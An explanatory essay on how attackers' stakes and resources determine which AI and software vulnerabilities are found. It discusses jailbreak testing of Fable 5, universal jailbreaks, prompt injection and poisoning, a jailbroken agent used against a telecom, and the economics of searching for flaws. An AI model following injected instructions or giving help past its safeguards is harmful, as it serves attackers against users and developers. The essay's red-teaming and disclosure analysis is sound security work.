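# How attackers' stakes and resources determine which AI vulnerabilities are found

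## What counts as finding an AI vulnerability, and who is looking?

A vulnerability in an AI system is a property that lets someone make the system do what its developer or owner meant to prevent. For example, a chatbot may give help it should refuse, or an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) may follow instructions that a stranger hid in an email. Many vulnerabilities go unnoticed until someone looks for them, and the people who look range from hobbyists to intelligence services. These people differ in their stakes and resources. Their stakes are what they gain by finding a vulnerability or lose by failing to. Their resources are the money, time, skill, staff, computing power and access they can use in the search.

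These differences matter because developers and governments judge AI systems largely by testing them. When testers find no vulnerabilities, the system may have none, or the testers may not have searched hard enough.

When a search finds no flaw, how much that lowers the probability of a flaw depends on the strength of the search. Suppose a tester believes with probability p that a system has a certain kind of flaw, and the search would find such a flaw, if it were there, with probability d. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that the flaw is there is p(1 − d) / (1 − pd). If p is 90%, a weak search with d at 10% lowers the probability to 89%, while a strong search with d at 90% lowers it to 47%. Both testers would report that they found no flaw. The value of d depends on who searched, what resources they used, and how badly they wanted to succeed.

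### A model that passed its tests

One example is Claude Fable 5, which the AI company Anthropic released on June 9, 2026. The underlying model is very capable at hacking, so Anthropic added safeguards, which are measures to stop it from giving harmful help. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, a government body that tests AI models) and several private organisations attacked those safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. ITPro quoted Anthropic as saying that a bug bounty, an offer to pay outsiders for reporting flaws, ran to over 1,000 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single reusable input that gets past the safeguards for most harmful requests in a subject area.

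The US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 three days after its launch, having learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic withdrew the model from all users and restored it on July 1.

Neither Anthropic nor the US government disputes that there was a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but the government considered the problem more serious than Anthropic did. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the testers had missed nothing serious, since the bypass got the model to point out some software vulnerabilities that weaker, publicly available models could also find. The presidential adviser David Sacks said that officials had warned Anthropic and that it had refused to fix the problem, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*.

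The bug-bounty firm 0DIN found other jailbreaks by running its catalogue of them against the model, as it does with every new model. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 of them worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 for Anthropic's previous model and 130 for the one before. This is the vendor's own count, and it isn't broken down by severity. Taken at face value, it means the safeguards had become much harder to bypass but could still be bypassed. The thousands of hours of testing were decent evidence about universal jailbreaks but rather poor evidence about narrow ones.

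Failing to find a universal jailbreak for a model does not show that none exists. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared four models, trying combinations of techniques both at random and with expert guidance. It found many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. For those two, the study gives the cost of a jailbreak only as "more than" a certain sum. An attacker using the same method would probably have to spend at least that much, and possibly far more. But attackers may use another method. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

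*Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) proposes searching systematically through the outputs a model can produce, instead of trying one clever input after another. With enough computing power, such a search would either find a jailbreak or give evidence that none exists under the conditions tested. This is an improvement in principle, but the result still depends on how much computing power the searcher has.

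### The basic terms

The vocabulary is easiest to learn from a system where little can go wrong. The British Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* (2024) introduced an experimental chatbot that helps people find information about business and trade, and discussed how users might manipulate it. Suppose its owners want it to discuss only those topics.

A safeguard might be training that makes the model refuse, or a filter on its inputs or outputs. In this example, it is a filter that blocks requests for poetry. If the filter lets some requests for limericks through, that gap is a flaw, even if no one ever asks for one. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to give help its safeguards should block, such as an oddly worded request that produces a limerick about sales tax. If the same wording also unlocks lasagne recipes, football predictions and nearly everything else off topic, it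 is a universal jailbreak.

The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in a prompt injection, where the system follows instructions that someone else has hidden in material it reads. For example, a chatbot asked about bakery licences might read a web page where a baker has planted an instruction, and then recommend that baker's products. Training-data poisoning happens earlier, when someone tampers with the material a model learns from so that it later behaves as they want. A prankster might fill enough web pages with the sporting victories of a made-up village that the next model repeats them as fact.

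Flaws in machine-learning models differ from ordinary software bugs. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that data, rather than a programmer's logic, shape a machine-learning model. Its flaws are therefore often harder to pin down, since there may be no faulty line of code, yet they can be easy to exploit.

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, use "flaw" more broadly, for any conditions that allow a breach of a safety or security policy, even when there is no attacker. Sources disagree more about what makes a jailbreak universal. *AI Security Leaderboard* requires success in more than 75% of attempts in at least one area of misuse. Anthropic uses the term for a jailbreak that unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviour. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, defines universality by whether the same added text works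 on many different requests, perhaps in unrelated subjects.

Whether a model passed can depend on how a jailbreak is defined. CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation, notes that AISI built a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic also said that no tester found a universal jailbreak. Both statements can be true only if AISI's jailbreak did not meet Anthropic's definition of "universal". Sometimes the parties disagree about whether there was a jailbreak at all. SecurityWeek reported that when a researcher published supposed examples of jailbroken output from Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of it came from another source and the rest contained only public information.

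### Existing, found, reported, exploited

People often confuse four things: a flaw existing, someone finding it, someone reporting it, and someone exploiting it. A flaw can exist without anyone finding it. Someone must find it before anyone can report or deliberately exploit it, but a flaw that has been found may be reported, exploited, both, or neither.

In November 2026, The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) described a flaw that attackers could use to get past a restricted mode of ChatGPT with specially crafted content and steal a user's conversations. Researchers had found the flaw, and a patch was already in place. The same month, Mascellino's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (2026) described attackers who had jailbroken an agent running the Chinese model DeepSeek and used it against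 a telecom company for two weeks. The attackers told no one, and the operation became known because investigators at Malbear Labs came across it.

Public records mainly include flaws that someone chose to report. They include exploitation only when a victim or an investigator notices it, and they miss flaws that their finders keep secret. Suppose bounty hunters and criminals each find 100 flaws, and the public learns of 90% of the hunters' flaws but only 1% of the criminals'. The record would then contain 90 flaws from hunters and one from criminals, and a reader would conclude that criminals find almost none. If criminals also find different kinds of flaws, the record will misrepresent which kinds are being found.

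Vulnerabilities found by honest people can also go unrecorded because vendors have no channel for reports or don't accept that type of vulnerability. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these, 36% had no public channel for reporting any vulnerability, and only 18% mentioned AI risks explicitly. Among the policies that addressed AI, 71% accepted reports of prompt injection, but only 27% accepted jailbreaks. The researchers also compared these policies with a public database of AI incidents and found that vendors and academics concentrated on technical vulnerabilities, while most incidents involved harmful or unsafe content.

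Vulnerability reports that reach an AI developer often aren't shared any further. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the same flaw might affect the competitors' systems too. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that require participants to keep flaws confidential, and Anthropic requires this even for flaws it has already fixed.

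The number of publicly known flaws depends partly on how many reporting channels exist and how freely people may discuss what they find. A developer that opens a generous reporting programme will therefore look less secure than a rival that has none.

### Who is looking

The table gives typical values, and individual searchers vary. The rows for criminals and states are the least certain because there is the least public information about those groups.

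| Searcher | Typical stakes | Time | Access | Disclose or keep silent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | Enjoyment, reputation | Evenings and weekends | The public product | Often post finds online, since attention is the reward |
| Contest players | Prizes, rankings | Hours to weeks, as the organiser decides | Targets the organiser has prepared | Hand finds to the organiser, who decides what to publish |
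| Bounty hunters | Payment for each accepted report | Weeks or months, while a programme runs | The public product, sometimes an early version | Report in order to earn the payment; confidentiality terms may then bar publication |
| Academics | Publications, careers | Months | The public product; models anyone can download | Publish, usually after warning the developer |
| Paid expert teams | Fees, future contracts | Days to weeks per job | Early versions, sometimes details of the safeguards | Tell the client; the contract limits the rest |
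| Government institutes | Public safety, influence on developers | Hours to weeks per model | Early versions, internal documents, non-public tools | Tell the developer; publish selectively |
| Criminals | Money | As long as it pays | The public product, stolen accounts, downloadable models | Keep silent, because a report leads to a fix; some sell the find |
| States | Intelligence, military advantage | Months to years | All of the above, plus what they can steal or compel | Weigh a fix that protects their own side against secret use |

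These groups differ in access as much as in money. A hobbyist has only a chat window. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers models, documentation, non-public tools and details of the safeguards, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) notes that earlier work relied primarily on jailbreaks from published papers, the academic row of the table. It assembled 28 jailbreaks from such papers, Anthropic's bug bounty and government testers. That collection is broader than most, but all of it comes from people who chose to disclose what they found, and none of it comes from the last two rows.

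States are the hardest to classify because they disclose some vulnerabilities and keep others secret. Anthropic quotes the US government's position that disclosing a newly discovered vulnerability serves the national interest "in the vast majority of cases". Outsiders never see the remaining cases. States also complicate Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which gives its lowest discoverability score to techniques that take months of specialist work. That seems right for most criminals, but a state can pay for those months of work, so the low score is much less reassuring when the attacker is a state.

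### Stakes without resources, and the reverse

The searchers with the most resources do not necessarily find the most vulnerabilities. Resources limit how much a searcher can put into a search, but how much they do put in depends on the stakes. Roughly speaking, a search stops being worthwhile when the resources it is expected to use are worth more than the expected gain.

A laboratory that builds leading models has expert staff, enormous computing power and complete access to its own system, but it may still not respond when someone reports a vulnerability. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed the company now called SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that its model had given guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, although the company had been given the finding for free and did not need to search for it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave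 suggest that companies may stay silent because, as legal scholars have warned, a written record of known risks could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. This is a single incident, reported by Barton-Cooper himself, and an overloaded inbox would also explain the lack of response.

A hypothetical fraudster works alone, with a cheap chatbot subscription and no technical training. A jailbreak that makes the chatbot write persuasive scam messages all day would raise his income at once, and he can fail every evening for a month and keep trying. He also doesn't need to beat the best safeguards. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, describes AISI tests in which experts needed about five hours to get past the protections against biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content. The fraudster will be slower than those experts, but the weaker safeguards probably cover what he wants.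 Other attackers also have strong motives and modest means. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking.

Anthropic's handling of jailbreak reports most clearly separates the effect of stakes from that of resources. The company takes reports of weapons-related jailbreaks through a closed programme with confidentiality agreements. After the government intervened, it set up a channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 that anyone may use without signing such an agreement. Users may publish once they have agreed the timing with the company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since the weapons risk is hardly smaller than the cyber risk. Anthropic had the means to open such a channel before June 2026, but that month the consequences of not having one became more serious.

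## When is it worth anyone's while to search for a flaw?

In the simplest model, a searcher who works for money needs an average of T hours to find one working flaw, each hour costs c, and the find is worth V to them. The search costs cT on average, so it is worth starting only if V is greater than cT.

In this model, every hour of searching has the same small chance of success, regardless of how many hours have already been spent. The chance of finding the flaw within t hours is 1 − e^(−t/T), where T is the average number of hours needed to find it and e is about 2.718. Someone prepared to search for T hours therefore has a 63% chance of finding it.

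Few people can afford to search until they find a flaw. Someone who gives up after t hours without a find makes an average profit of (V − cT) × (1 − e^(−t/T)). The first bracket determines whether the searcher gains or loses on average, and it doesn't depend on t. If a flaw is worth less than the average cost of finding it, even a short search therefore loses money on average, though less than a long one. A small budget limits how long someone can search, but it doesn't make starting a search unprofitable.

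### An illustrative search

Suppose, for illustration, that T is 2,000 hours and c is $100 an hour, so the flaw costs $200,000 to find on average. The developer offers a $25,000 bounty, which would pay for 250 hours of work. That much work has a 12% chance of finding the flaw, so a bounty hunter who tries it loses about $20,600 on average. A thief who could use the same flaw to steal $5 million would take 25 times the average cost of finding it. Even a thief who can afford only 250 hours, with the same 12% chance, comes out about $564,000 ahead on average.

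If ten hunters search independently for up to 250 hours each, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − e^(−2,500/2,000), or 71%. This is a good deal for the developer, but if only the first report earns the bounty, the hunters can expect about $17,800 between them for work that costs about $235,000. A lone hunter would break even only by valuing their time at $12.50 an hour or less. The people who take part anyway probably place a low value on their time, work much faster than average, or like the work. How much a larger reward would change this has to be measured.

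The figure of 71% also assumes that the hunters don't repeat each other's attempts. If all ten tried the same things in the same order, their joint chance would still be 12%. If their methods overlapped enough to amount to three independent searches, it would be 31%. To estimate the cost of a universal jailbreak, *AI Security Leaderboard* multiplies the cost of testing one candidate by the number of candidates an attacker should expect to test, then corrects for such overlap by adjusting for near-duplicates.

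A failed search also gives a lower bound on T. A search of 3T hours misses the flaw only 5% of the time, so a tester who has searched for 6,000 hours without finding it can be 95% confident that T is above 2,000 hours. *AI Security Leaderboard* applies this rule to the models on which it found no universal jailbreak. For these models, it reports roughly how much money an attacker would spend trying a third as many candidates as the researchers did.

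### What counts as cost and as value

A suspected flaw becomes a find only once someone has checked that it works. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), which models vulnerability research done with language models, separates the cost of generating candidate reports from the cost of reproducing them and removing duplicates. A tool that produces many poor candidates can make each real flaw more expensive to find, even when the candidates cost almost nothing to generate. The paper also distinguishes the cost of producing a find from its market price. Costs limit how many flaws come up for sale, but the price also depends on what buyers will pay.

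A criminal has further costs after finding a flaw. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, counts the cost of finding suitable victims and of turning access into money, and averages the gain over all attacks, including those that fail. For example, banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves with stolen bank passwords need "money mules", who accept a reversible transfer and send the money on in a form that nobody can reverse. Each mule can be used for only one or two transfers before they start to bounce, so the shortage of mules, rather than of passwords, limits the trade. V can also be far smaller than the trouble an attack causes. Herley mentions a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and apparently earned its owners $2.7 million.

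V also depends on how long the flaw stays open. Suppose the thief in the example steals $50,000 a day for 100 days. If the developer closed the flaw after four days, it would be worth $200,000 to the thief, exactly what it costs to find, and the thief would have no reason to begin. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) derives a similar general result from a game in which the defender moves first and the attacker responds. Once the defender's rate of finding flaws, multiplied by the rate of repairing them, reaches a certain threshold, the attacker's best search effort is zero. Below the threshold, better defence may at first make the attacker search harder to keep competing, but the probability of a successful attack doesn't rise. Searchers in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) also compete to be first, and they leave a system alone if they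 expect to lose by targeting it.

### One attacker against a much richer defender

*Why Information Security is Hard*, a 2001 paper by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, gives an example in which attackers and defenders both search for flaws and the side with more money usually doesn't win.

Suppose a large product, such as the Windows 2000 operating system, has 1,000,000 bugs, and each takes an average of 1,000,000,000 hours of testing to show up. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer to get a list of informers. He has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian is defending the computer and has to find Paddy's bug before Paddy does. With the source code, dozens of PhDs and the help of allied governments, he can test for 10,000,000 hours a year.

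With a million bugs in the system, a tester finds one every 1,000 hours (1,000,000,000 divided by 1,000,000). Paddy, the attacker, therefore finds one bug in a year. Brian, the defender, has 10,000 times as many hours and finds 10,000 bugs (10,000,000 divided by 1,000), which is 1% of the total. The chance that Paddy's bug is among them is therefore 1%. The 2001 paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, both ten times too high on its own assumptions. Anderson's later textbook chapter *System Evaluation and Assurance* has the correct figures.

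The chapter also gives Brian 50,000 computer science graduates, which raises his total to 100,000,000 hours a year. After ten years, the chance that he has found any particular bug is 63%. But by then the attacker has found ten bugs, and the chance that Brian has found all ten is about 1%.

Brian needs to find a particular bug while Paddy can use any of them, so an average search takes Paddy 1,000 hours and Brian a billion. This gap depends on the bugs being numerous and independent, and Anderson discusses what happens when they aren't. If only 1% of the bugs matter for security, Paddy needs 100 helpers to keep finding one usable bug a year, which helps Brian only a little. Brian benefits more if a single fix removes a whole class of bugs, or if the part of the system that has to be secure is small enough to search completely.

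Nobody knows how well this describes AI models. 0DIN's count of working jailbreaks fell sharply from one Anthropic model to the next, which looks more like the effect of a few broad fixes than of dozens of separate repairs. That would help Brian. But 0DIN's catalogue contains only jailbreaks that somebody had already found, and the fixes may have been less effective against undiscovered ones.

### Why each further flaw costs more to find

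In Anderson's example all bugs are equally hard to find, but in real systems some appear within minutes and others take years. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999) worked out how testing affects such a mixture in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*.

A single bug survives t random tests with probability e^(−Et), where E is the share of tests that trigger it. If a system had only that bug, its expected failure rate would fall exponentially. In a large system, however, testers first remove the bugs that show up often, leaving those that rarely do. Brady and colleagues proved that the system's failure rate then falls more slowly, as k/t over a wide range of t, where k is a constant that depends on the system's initial quality and how much of it the testers cover. IBM's records of bugs in its mainframe operating systems had already shown this pattern. The average time to the next failure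 is t/k, so it grows only in proportion to the testing already done. Each tenfold increase in testing removes about the same number of bugs, so going from 10,000 hours to 100,000 removes about as many as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

From this we can roughly estimate what defenders must spend to make an attacker's search unprofitable. The thief who stands to gain $5 million and spends $100 an hour gives up once the next flaw would take more than 50,000 hours to find. To make flaws that hard to find, the defenders must test for 50,000 × k hours. If they also pay $100 an hour, this costs them $5 million × k, which is as much as the thief hopes to steal if k is 1 and ten times as much if k is 10.

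Even this calculation may be too optimistic for the defenders, because it assumes that the attacker searches the way they did. In Brady and colleagues' experience, a team of testers soon reaches diminishing returns, but another tester given the same software often finds important bugs quite quickly. Their result also assumes that someone fixes each bug as it appears and that no new ones are introduced. A developer that releases a new AI model every few months presumably loses some of the benefit of its earlier testing each time.

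Rescorla (2004), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, looked for such an improvement in vulnerability records and found that the number of remaining flaws fell very slowly. For the two operating systems with the longest records, Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, the decline was much slower than an earlier study had suggested. Rescorla concluded that removing one flaw may achieve little if many others remain.

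### Why most flaws are never attacked

If a lone attacker with 1,000 hours a year can break any large system, it is odd that most computer users come to no harm. Florêncio and Herley (2013) try to explain this in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*. They cite a survey in which 20% of users had a pet's name or a significant date as a password, but also estimates that criminals take over fewer than 5% of accounts each year.

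Their explanation is that an attack has to pay on average over everyone the attacker tries it on. Take a bank account that holds $100 and has the owner's dog's name as its password. Suppose 1% of users choose such a password, and a program can discover the dog's name for 1% of users and the bank username for 1%. The attack then opens one account for every million users tried. Because the method is so simple, perhaps 100 attackers try it and all get into the same accounts, so each earns an average of $1 per million users. Per user, that is 100 million times less than the $100 in the account, and each attacker still has to pay for collecting the names of a million people's dogs.

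An attacker who could tell in advance which accounts were vulnerable would make money, but these accounts are hard to tell from the rest. Herley calculates that if one target in 10,000 is profitable and one in 20 attacks must succeed, the attacker must find a visible feature 500 times more common among profitable targets than among the rest. Without such a feature, careless users are safe because most other people aren't careless in the same way.

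Attackers also leave a flaw alone when there is an easier way to get the same money. Florêncio and Herley mention an attack that made shop terminals accept a stolen European bank card without the right PIN. Criminals had little need for it, since the same shops accepted American cards, which had no such protection.

The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because they describe different attackers. Paddy wants one list from one computer, and Anderson assumes the list is worth a year of Paddy's evenings. Florêncio and Herley's criminal will take money from anyone and moves on when a target is too much trouble. Florêncio and Herley also say that an attacker who has picked out a single victim looks for that victim's weakest point, as Paddy does.

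AI systems probably face both attackers who have to find vulnerable victims and attackers who don't. Someone who plants a prompt injection on a web page to rob whoever's assistant reads it will gain nothing from most visitors, because they won't have a vulnerable assistant, or one with access to anything valuable. Someone who uses a jailbreak to get forbidden help needs only one model to give it and can benefit without finding victims, though a fraudster still has to find people to defraud afterwards.

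### Attackers who avoid new work

An attacker who already has one working method gains less from another. If the thief in the example can already steal $4.9 million of the $5 million with an old flaw, a new one adds only $100,000, so spending $200,000 to look for it would lose money.

*The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) builds a theory on this idea. In the model, developing a new exploit (a working method of using a flaw) is expensive and reusing an old one is cheap. Attackers therefore do best to delay developing a new exploit until so many victims have repaired the old flaw that using it is no longer profitable. Under ordinary assumptions about how much people prefer money now to money later, that delay is 100 days or more.

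They tested this on about two million attack records from the security company Symantec, covering more than a million computers for up to three years. When a computer was attacked twice, 1,000 days apart, both attacks used the same exploit about 20% of the time. Mass attackers generally used only one exploit per version of a program. The apparent exception was a pair of flaws in Internet Explorer 7, but the second exploit was largely a copy of the first with the variables renamed, so it took almost no work to write. The researchers also cite earlier work that found attacks on the web used about 100 of the 50,000 flaws then listed in public databases.

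The evidence fits the theory, but Allodi and colleagues concede that the same pattern could arise if only a few people had the skill to write exploits, or if attackers had trouble finding suppliers. Their data come from one company's customers, can't include attacks that its software didn't detect, and cover only mass attackers. Groups that go after a few valuable targets behave differently, and so do criminals who specialise in chip-and-PIN cards, who update their methods quickly.

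If people who misuse AI are equally averse to work, most of them will reuse a known jailbreak or switch to a model with weaker safeguards before they search for a new flaw. There would then be few serious attempts to break the best-protected models until the easier options stopped being good enough.

### Which flaws stay hidden

In the model, a flaw is worth looking for only if the reward covers the cost of the search. At $100 an hour, the $25,000 bounty covers up to 250 hours of searching and the $5 million theft covers up to 50,000. Bounty hunters should report the flaws that take up to 250 hours to find. Flaws that take between 250 and 50,000 hours are worth finding only for thieves, who keep quiet about them, so the developer sees no reports of them and may take this as a sign of safety. Nobody who works for money looks for flaws that take longer than 50,000 hours, but these can become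 worth finding when the system starts to guard something more valuable or when searching gets cheaper.

Other flaws stay hidden because the system isn't worth attacking. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) reports the computer scientist Adam Chlipala's argument that this was the main protection most software had. The few experts who could find serious flaws focused on systems for which buyers paid well for zero-days (flaws unknown to the system's maker) and left most other code alone. Chlipala expects automated searching to end that protection.

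According to Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, bank security processors, the devices that protect the PINs of cash machine cards, had been around for about 20 years, and few people outside the payment industry paid them any attention. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. The first attacks probably lowered T by showing where to look, and raised V by making the subject fashionable. The absence of known flaws before then had been very weak evidence that the processors were secure.

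V measures what a flaw is worth to the person who finds it, which can be unrelated to the harm it does. A chatbot that sometimes recommends a dangerous combination of medicines could injure many people without making anyone money, so criminals have no reason to look for the flaw. It will be found only if someone pays for the search, searches for free, or comes across it by accident.

### Searchers who don't fit the model

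Searchers rarely know in advance how many hours a flaw will take to find on average. Suppose a flaw is worth $100,000, an hour of searching costs $100, and the average search time is equally likely to be 200 hours or 20,000 hours. The first hour has an expected return of about $250, so the search is worth starting. Each failed hour makes the harder case more likely, and after about 290 hours the expected return from another hour falls below $100, so a sensible searcher stops. If the average search time was 20,000 hours, the flaw is almost certainly still in the system.

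Some people search for flaws because they enjoy it, or because they want something that is hard to value in money. In the early 1990s the broadcaster Sky encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek*. Anderson relates that students in Germany, who had no legal way to subscribe, put considerable effort into breaking the encryption. At $100 an hour, this would have been a very expensive way to watch television. The model can accommodate such cases if V includes enjoyment and fame, much as Allodi and colleagues count praise on hacker forums as revenue. But unless somebody measures these separately, every search that takes place is taken as proof that V was greater than cT, and the model can't be wrong. Florêncio and Herley avoid this problem by excluding curiosity, revenge, fame and long-running targeted campaigns from their theory.

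Luck matters most when a system has many users. Suppose 10,000 people each spend one hour playing with a chatbot. If each is as likely per hour to find the 2,000-hour flaw as the expert hunters were, the chance that at least one finds it is more than 99%, even if none of them decided that searching was worthwhile. Casual users are surely much worse at finding flaws than experts. If they are 100 times worse, the chance drops to 5%, though a popular chatbot has far more than 10,000 users. A lucky user may also fail to recognise the flaw, or never mention it to anyone.

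Comparing V with cT matters little for attackers with practically no budget limit. Cantelli-Forti, Marasco and colleagues (2026), in *Make the Adversary Spend More*, study decoy computers that waste intruders' time. In their model, an attacker continues as long as the expected value of the target exceeds the cost of the operation, and they call that value "effectively unbounded for a mission-driven adversary". Decoys can't make the attack too expensive for such an adversary, so they can only cause delay and gather intelligence. Herley insists that gain is never infinite, but he is writing about profit-seeking criminals.

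Even a state has a limited number of skilled people, and it may need results by a certain date. A large budget mainly buys speed. A hundred people searching independently for the 2,000-hour flaw would find it in 20 hours on average, leaving the developer less than a day to find it first. Their wages would total $200,000, the same as for one person searching full-time for a year.

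## What did well-funded attackers find in ordinary computer security that others missed?

If stakes and resources determine who searches for flaws, governments and their suppliers should have found some that nobody else did. AI models are too new to provide much evidence on this, but computer security has a record of about fifty years. Some of its secrets have become public, though presumably not the best-kept ones.

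### A method that stayed secret for 16 years

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt the data that its cash machines exchanged with a central computer. The result became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. IBM published the whole algorithm but not the reasons for its design, and many people suspected a hidden trapdoor. But Coppersmith (1994), one of the designers, wrote in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that by 1974 the team knew of a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, and built DES to withstand it.

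A single message is hard to trace through DES because unknown bits of the secret key enter at every step. Differential cryptanalysis instead follows two messages and looks only at the difference between them. DES mixes the same key bits into both messages, so they cancel out of the difference. DES then passes the messages through lookup tables, which turn some differences into others more often than chance would. In one table, a particular input difference produces the same output difference for 8 of the 32 possible pairs, where an even spread over 16 outcomes would give 2. With enough pairs, these biases reveal the key, but because of the designers' precautions, the attacker must get the target machine to encrypt about 160 trillion messages.

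After talks with the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, IBM kept the method secret. It would have worked against many other ciphers, and publishing it would have weakened America's lead over other countries. The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began working on the same idea in 1988, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990.

Nobody has published what IBM spent, but Coppersmith names ten developers and several consultants, so the team was not enormous. The main thing academics lacked in 1974 was probably a reason to look, rather than money, since very few people outside governments studied ciphers. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi published another method, linear cryptanalysis, which needs far fewer messages to break DES. The cipher has so little special protection against it that its designers had probably not thought of it.

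### Flame and Stuxnet

Flame is a spying program that researchers discovered in May 2012 on computers in the Middle East, mostly in Iran. Malware experts were almost certain that a state had built it, and the Washington Post reported that the United States and Israel had built it together. It spread by posing as a Windows update, which required a forged Microsoft signature.

A digital signature normally covers a short fingerprint of a file instead of the file itself, and MD5 is an old way of computing such fingerprints. If two files have the same MD5 fingerprint, which cryptographers call a collision, a signature on one is also valid for the other. Academics produced the first MD5 collisions in 2004, and by 2009 they could use them to forge certificates. The makers of the Flame malware used an unpublished variant of that attack, according to CWI, a research institute in Amsterdam. Marc Stevens,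 a CWI cryptographer who had worked on the academic attack, at first assumed that they had copied it.

*Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, by Fillinger and Stevens, estimates how much computing the attack required. One collision would have taken a single processor core about 40,000 hours, and the forgers probably needed many attempts. Finishing each attempt in three days would have required about 560 cores, which a university group could have managed. The published method needed about 1/27 as much computing. The reconstruction found evidence of considerable expertise but not of a superior technique.

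So Flame's makers stood out mainly for finding somewhere to use the mathematics, not for having better mathematics. Microsoft had been replacing MD5 since at least 2008 but overlooked one licensing service that still signed with it. Flame was active from 2010 at the latest, and possibly from 2007, so everyone else may have missed this oversight for years.

Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, used four zero-days. The security company Symantec estimated in its *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* that a core team of five to ten people developed it over six months, or 2.5 to 5 years of labour, not counting testers and managers. The attackers also needed the plant's design documents and a replica of its equipment to test on, which may well have cost more than the zero-days. According to SC Magazine's *Stuxnet examined at Vancouver conference*, the program ran for at least a year before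 anyone discovered it in 2010.

iTnews' *Stuxnet dissected* reports that the security industry had noticed some of the four flaws as early as late 2008 but hadn't seen what they could do in combination. A criminal program had already used one, and a magazine had described another in 2009, but Microsoft fixed both only after Stuxnet came to light. With these two, the attackers had an advantage over the defenders partly because they took the flaws seriously.

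### Two ways into an iPhone

NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells phone spyware to governments, had to admit in court that it spends tens of millions of dollars a year on ways to install the spyware, according to Meta's *Winning the Fight Against Spyware Merchant NSO* (2025). One of these was FORCEDENTRY, a "zero-click" attack that took over an iPhone through a message its owner didn't have to open. The Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found it on a Saudi activist's phone. In *FORCEDENTRY* (2021), Marczak, Scott-Railton and colleagues say they believe it had been in use since at least February 2021. They sent the evidence to Apple on September 7, and Apple released a fix six days later.

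Beer and Groß (2021), of Google's Project Zero, called NSO's iPhone exploit one of the most technically sophisticated they had ever seen. Yet the flaw it used was a well-known kind of arithmetic error. The error was in freely available code for reading an obscure format for scanned documents, which iPhones ran on incoming images, so anyone could have looked for it. Exploiting it was harder because the format has no programming language in which to write an attack. NSO's engineers therefore built a small simulated computer out of more than 70,000 elementary operations and ran the next stage of the attack on that. A volunteer might well have found the error and reported a crash, but it seems much less likely that a volunteer would have done the rest, especially as the exploit also had to get around a layer of protection Apple had recently added.

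Operation Triangulation, a campaign against iPhones, stayed secret for longer. The Russian security company Kaspersky discovered it while monitoring its office Wi-Fi, and many of the targeted phones belonged to its own employees. Paganini (2023) reports that the campaign had begun by 2019, about four years earlier. The attackers exploited four zero-days, which Kaspersky identified, and an undocumented feature of Apple's hardware. *New iPhone Exploit Uses Four Zero-Days* (Schneier, 2024) reports that this feature let them bypass protections that were supposed to hold even after an attacker had tampered with the core of the operating system.

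Nobody has publicly established who was behind Triangulation or what it cost. Kaspersky's researchers couldn't say how the attackers had learned of the hardware feature. The attackers may have studied the chip for a very long time, or they may have had inside information. If they had inside information, an outside team with the same budget might never have found the feature.

Each time attackers use a secret exploit, somebody may notice it. Marczak and colleagues argue that NSO keeps getting caught because it sells to governments that use its products recklessly, often against activists who then ask for help. IBM used differential cryptanalysis only for defence, which left no such traces, and the technique stayed secret four times as long as Triangulation.

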